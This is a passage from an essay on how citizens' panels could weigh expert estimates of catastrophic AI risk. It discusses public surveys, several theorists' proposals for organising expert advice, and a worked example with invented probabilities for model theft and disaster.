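*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) described a future in which people use generative AI to resolve legal conflicts, asked respondents how acceptable the risk was, and had them explain the trade-off in their own words. A citizens' panel could use such explanations to distinguish people who expect the AI to make mistakes, which better accuracy would address, from people who dislike the idea of a machine judging people at all.

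Researchers at the University of Queensland have asked about probabilities directly. After their first survey of Australians, in early 2024, one of them said it was unclear whether more obvious trade-offs would have changed the answers. Their 2025 survey of 933 people made the trade-offs explicit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80 percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

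These answers imply how much worse a person thinks one error is than the other. The delay removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than 22 times as bad as waiting ten years (1 ÷ 0.045 is about 22). By the error-cost formula, a person who refuses the 1 percent gamble must think a catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as going without the benefits. Someone could consistently hold both views.

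A regulator shouldn't simply adopt these ratios, because they come from people who had little time to think and heard no arguments. The respondents also had to assume that a delay would cut the risk tenfold, which experts would dispute. But the survey shows that members of the public can answer questions of this kind, and a panel could start with the same questions and spend several days on them.

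### Four ways to organise the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, whom Wynne criticises, stay closest to the division-of-labour argument. They would divide a public decision about technology into a technical phase and a political phase. In the technical phase, only people with relevant expertise would judge the evidence, though that expertise could come from experience instead of a degree. In the political phase, every citizen would have an equal say, and the public could reject the experts' advice but should not misrepresent it.

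This would let a network administrator help estimate the chance that someone steals an AI model, while keeping people from voting for whichever estimate they prefer. Collins and Evans accept that some politics gets into technical work and think experts should try to keep it out. But trying may not be enough, because if all the experts make the same choice, such as counting only deaths, citizens in the political phase may never learn that they made it.

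Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, wants to make such choices visible. He argues that expert committees should resist the pressure to agree on one answer and instead set out contrasting specialist views, with the reasons for each. He calls this advice "plural and conditional" because it contains more than one view and each conclusion depends on stated assumptions. For example, experts might report that a model is very unlikely to cause a disaster if nobody can steal it, but much more dangerous if a foreign government can.

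The hedged reporting that Betz recommends could produce a single range from 0.01 to 1 percent. Under Stirling's approach, citizens would also learn that the low end of the range assumes good security and the high end assumes bad security. They could then ask which assumption was more plausible, or demand better security.

He also uses an "uncertainty matrix" to separate four conditions that people often lump together as risk. In his terms, experts face *risk* when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. They face *ambiguity* when they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, and *ignorance* when there may be outcomes they have not thought of. The distinction helps a citizens' panel because each condition needs a different response. For instance, more tests may reduce uncertainty,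 but they cannot resolve ambiguity.

Stirling thinks politicians find it easiest to manipulate advice that gives one definitive answer. Advice that presents several views can make political pressure visible, since a minister who acts on one view has to ignore the others in public. The Grantham Centre's *Keep it complex?* acknowledges that such advice may not give anyone a clear answer. A minister with a dozen conditional estimates could also pick the most convenient one, so somebody still has to compare them.

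In her dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk rejected the division of labour between experts who supply facts and citizens who supply values, because it presupposes that science is free of values. She proposes a new version of Kantrowitz's science court, whose judges were to be scientists who ruled only on disputed facts. In her version, described in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, rival experts argue their cases and cross-examine one another before a jury of randomly selected citizens. The jurors consider what each expert view would imply given their own values, and then recommend a policy.

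Her example of what the court might prevent is the American swine flu programme of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, the director of the Center for Disease Control phoned the members of an advisory committee to make sure they would not oppose vaccinating everyone. Forty million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A later report concluded that the scientists had been overconfident and had suppressed dissent. Vaccination might still have been a reasonable gamble given what they knew, but a jury that heard the doubters could have asked what would be lost by following the Center's original recommendation to make the vaccine and wait to use it.

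Anyone who argues that facts and values are entangled in technical estimates has to explain how people without technical training can examine those estimates. Cross-examination partly solves this problem. A rival expert who knows where to look for a hidden assumption has every reason to point it out, which leaves the jurors to judge whether the reply is convincing.

*Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that many of the court's jurors would arrive with opinions about the subject and that legislators could ignore the verdict. The French climate convention justifies the second worry. The president promised to pass on its proposals "without a filter", but the government weakened several important ones and most never took effect in their original form (Ter-Minassian, 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*).

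A court also depends on existing research. If nobody has studied whether a narrower AI model could do the same medical work, no witness can give evidence about it. In *Politics and expertise*, Pamuk (2022) therefore wants the public to influence research priorities, and would distribute some science funding by lottery so that unconventional work has a chance. She also argues that a democracy may withdraw money from especially dangerous research, because the people who would bear the risk should have a say.

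Citizens could also decide how bad each error would be before the experts report. If they have said that a missed disaster is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators can use that judgment instead of their own when deciding how many tests to run or how to classify an ambiguous log. Setting the ratio early also stops anyone from choosing it to suit the results.

But citizens can't anticipate every choice an evaluator will face, and they need some facts before they can set the ratio, such as how much medical progress a false alarm would prevent. So their first answer should be provisional, and they should explain any later change.

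### A worked example

These approaches can be combined. Suppose the company from the earlier example applies to train its stronger model, and a citizens' panel must advise the regulator. The panel can recommend releasing the model to the public, restricting it to approved hospitals and laboratories, allowing only a narrower model trained on biology, or refusing permission. The figures that follow are invented.

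Before they hear any estimates, members agree on three things:

1. **The disaster.** They want to know the chance that the model will cause at least a million deaths within ten years, if other companies and governments behave as they do now.
2. **The maximum risk.** Members first suggest 1 in 100. They also say that a disaster would be 999 times as bad as needlessly refusing permission, which by the error-cost formula implies a maximum of 1 in 1,000. Since the two answers conflict, they discuss both again, keep the ratio and lower the maximum to 0.1 percent.
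3. **The standard of proof.** An option passes only if an expert team's whole range is at or below the maximum.

Asking for both a ratio and a maximum gives members a chance to catch a mistake that neither question would reveal alone. The standard of proof also affects which options pass. An option with a range of 0.02 to 0.15 percent fails under this rule but would pass under a rule based only on the middle of the range.

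Three expert teams then report. Team A thinks the company's security is good. Team B, a group of security specialists, thinks thieves are much more likely to succeed in copying the model than Team A estimates. Team C agrees with Team A about theft but thinks the panel's definition of disaster is too narrow, so it also counts a permanent loss of political freedom. The panel lets Team C use the broader definition as long as the team states that it is doing so.

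| Option | Team A | Team B | Team C | Result if the maximum is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0.3–2% | 0.5–4% | 1.5–10% | Fails under all three |
| Restricted use | 0.01–0.05% | 0.2–1% | 0.02–0.08% | Passes under A and C, fails under B |
| Biology-only model | 0.001–0.005% | 0.002–0.008% | 0.003–0.009% | Passes under all three |

The panel can reject public release without deciding whether a loss of political freedom counts as a disaster, because the option fails even under Team A's narrower definition. It can also find the biology-only model acceptable without deciding who is right about theft. Only the verdict on restricted use depends on a disputed assumption, so members should spend their time on that option.

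Under questioning, Teams A and B turn out to agree that a stolen model would have a 1 to 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Team A puts the chance of theft at 1 percent and Team B at 20 percent, and multiplying gives the ranges in the table:

- Team A: 1% × 1% = 0.01%, and 1% × 5% = 0.05%
- Team B: 20% × 1% = 0.2%, and 20% × 5% = 1%

The members can now work out how small the chance of theft must be. If a stolen model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total stays within 0.1 percent if the chance of theft is at most 2 percent. If a stolen model has only a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of theft can be as high as 10 percent. So restricted use passes if the chance of theft is at most 2 percent and fails if it is above 10 percent. In between, the answer depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be.

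This is a much easier question than whether AI is safe. Members can ask how often thieves have taken comparable secrets from other companies, and whether each team had criminals or foreign governments in mind. They could also recommend granting a licence only if outside specialists try to steal the model and fail. Such a test would expose poor security, but it could hardly prove that security was good enough. Even 150 failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 2 percent per attempt, and a determined government could try many times in ten years.

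Some members may prefer a different ratio. If a disaster were only 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the maximum would be 1 percent and restricted use would pass under all three teams' estimates, so the dispute about theft would no longer affect the result. A divided panel should therefore report the outcome for each ratio with substantial support rather than average the members' answers.

Real forecasters disagree much as Teams A and C do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts differed partly over what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others counted the main dangers from other sources separately. The conditions behind a forecast are easier to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,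 which summarises the Delphi study of catastrophic risks, labels its probabilities with a time period and an assumption about precautions. A citizens' panel should insist on such labels for the probabilities it is given.

### How the panel could still go wrong

The choice of options can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose the organisers had asked only whether to permit restricted use or refuse the company altogether. The members would have compared the danger with the loss of all the medical benefits. But if the biology-only model would provide 80 percent of those benefits, turning down restricted use costs only the other 20 percent. The most extra risk worth accepting for the stronger model is then

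0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 999) = about 0.02%

or 1 in 5,000. Restricted use no longer passes even under Team A's estimate, which runs up to 0.05 percent. The members' values and the experts' evidence are the same as before, but the recommendation has changed because someone mentioned another option.

Pollsters see the same effect. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57 percent of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed preferred a ban on local data centers to data centers with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety rules and protections for workers. Voters who changed sides were not necessarily inconsistent, because they may have liked data centers with rules best and data centers without rules least. A citizens' panel therefore needs the power to add options, and should start with the question of purpose,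 the first of Jasanoff's four focal points.

Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of witnesses. In the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped to fund the event, gave the introductory briefing and spoke again on the second day. The participants later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, named EPFL among the possible recipients, and left with a more favourable view of AI.

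None of this proves bias. Residents trusted universities far more than technology companies before the assembly met, and people may worry less about AI once they understand it better. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but listeners can't easily notice an argument that nobody made, so that score is weak evidence that the briefings were balanced. It would be safer to have people with opposing views choose the witnesses and to let members call one or two of their own.

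Inviting dissenters is also risky, because they may be wrong. Pamuk gives the example of the Stanford professor John Ioannidis, who used an early study of Covid infections to lobby against strict lockdowns before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers later found the study badly done. A jury that heard him without a competent opponent could have been misled, and giving each side equal time might make a weak case look as strong as a good one. Members should be free to conclude that one of the three teams has not justified its figures.

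A threshold can also be too vague to apply. Noetel reports that 94 percent of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but that standard can be read in at least two ways. He gives aviation's risk as a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and as about 150 deaths a year. If training a model is like taking a flight, the limit might be 1 in 30 million. If AI may cause an average of 150 deaths a year, the limit on the chance of a disaster that kills a million people is about 1 in 6,700 a year, which is roughly 4,500 times as permissive.

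Vague wording can also hide disagreement within a majority. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. One respondent might accept a year without accidents as demonstration, and another only a mathematical proof. A panel can avoid this by stating the harm, the period, the maximum probability and the standard of proof, as in the example. Before it reports, it could also ask two officials to apply its rule separately to the same invented case. If their verdicts differ, the wording needs more work.

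Finally, citizens may defer to experts about values as well as facts. Ter-Minassian notes that members of the French climate convention sometimes felt experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with the members' priorities. Someone who has just learned the basics of AI from a specialist may find it hard to say that the specialist is too willing to accept risk.

Organisers could look for this by having each member privately write down how bad each error would be, before the experts speak and again afterwards. A member would have a good reason to lower the ratio from 999 to 99 if she learned that the research could save far more lives than she had thought, because a needless refusal would then do more harm. If she lowered it because the experts all seemed comfortable with a 1 percent risk, she would have adopted their risk tolerance. Organisers can't distinguish the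 two cases by the numbers alone, so members should also write down what changed their minds.

### How much would members need to understand?

Members of the panel in the example would need to understand that a thief can copy a model and run it without the company's safeguards, and that a model may behave differently outside a test, but they would not need to know how to train one. They would also have to be comfortable with small probabilities. Someone who can't see why a 20 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of disaster after a theft give a 1 percent chance of both would have to trust whoever did the multiplication.

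There is some evidence that people can learn this much. Zhang reports that by the end of the American assembly, nearly all the participants felt informed enough to explain what AI is and does. But this was their own assessment, and explaining what AI does is easier than noticing that an estimate of theft left out foreign governments. At a discussion the Collective Intelligence Project held with OpenAI in 2023, one participant discovered that users could not generally teach a chatbot new traits just by talking to it. A few minutes' explanation corrected the misunderstanding, but only because the subject had come up.

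Collins and Evans use "interactional expertise" to mean the ability to discuss a technical subject fluently with specialists without being able to do their work. People usually acquire it by spending a long time among them, so few panel members would have it after eight days. They would rely on the rival teams to expose each other's weak points, which fails when the teams share an assumption. If all three teams believed that the company's tests had revealed everything the model could do, probably nobody at the hearing would question that.

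The panel could hire its own technical adviser to look for assumptions that the experts share. The adviser would have values too, and might overlook the same things as everyone else in the field. Sceptics who say that lay people do not understand machine learning are therefore partly right. Citizens can weigh a dispute that experts have raised much more easily than they can discover one that no expert has mentioned.
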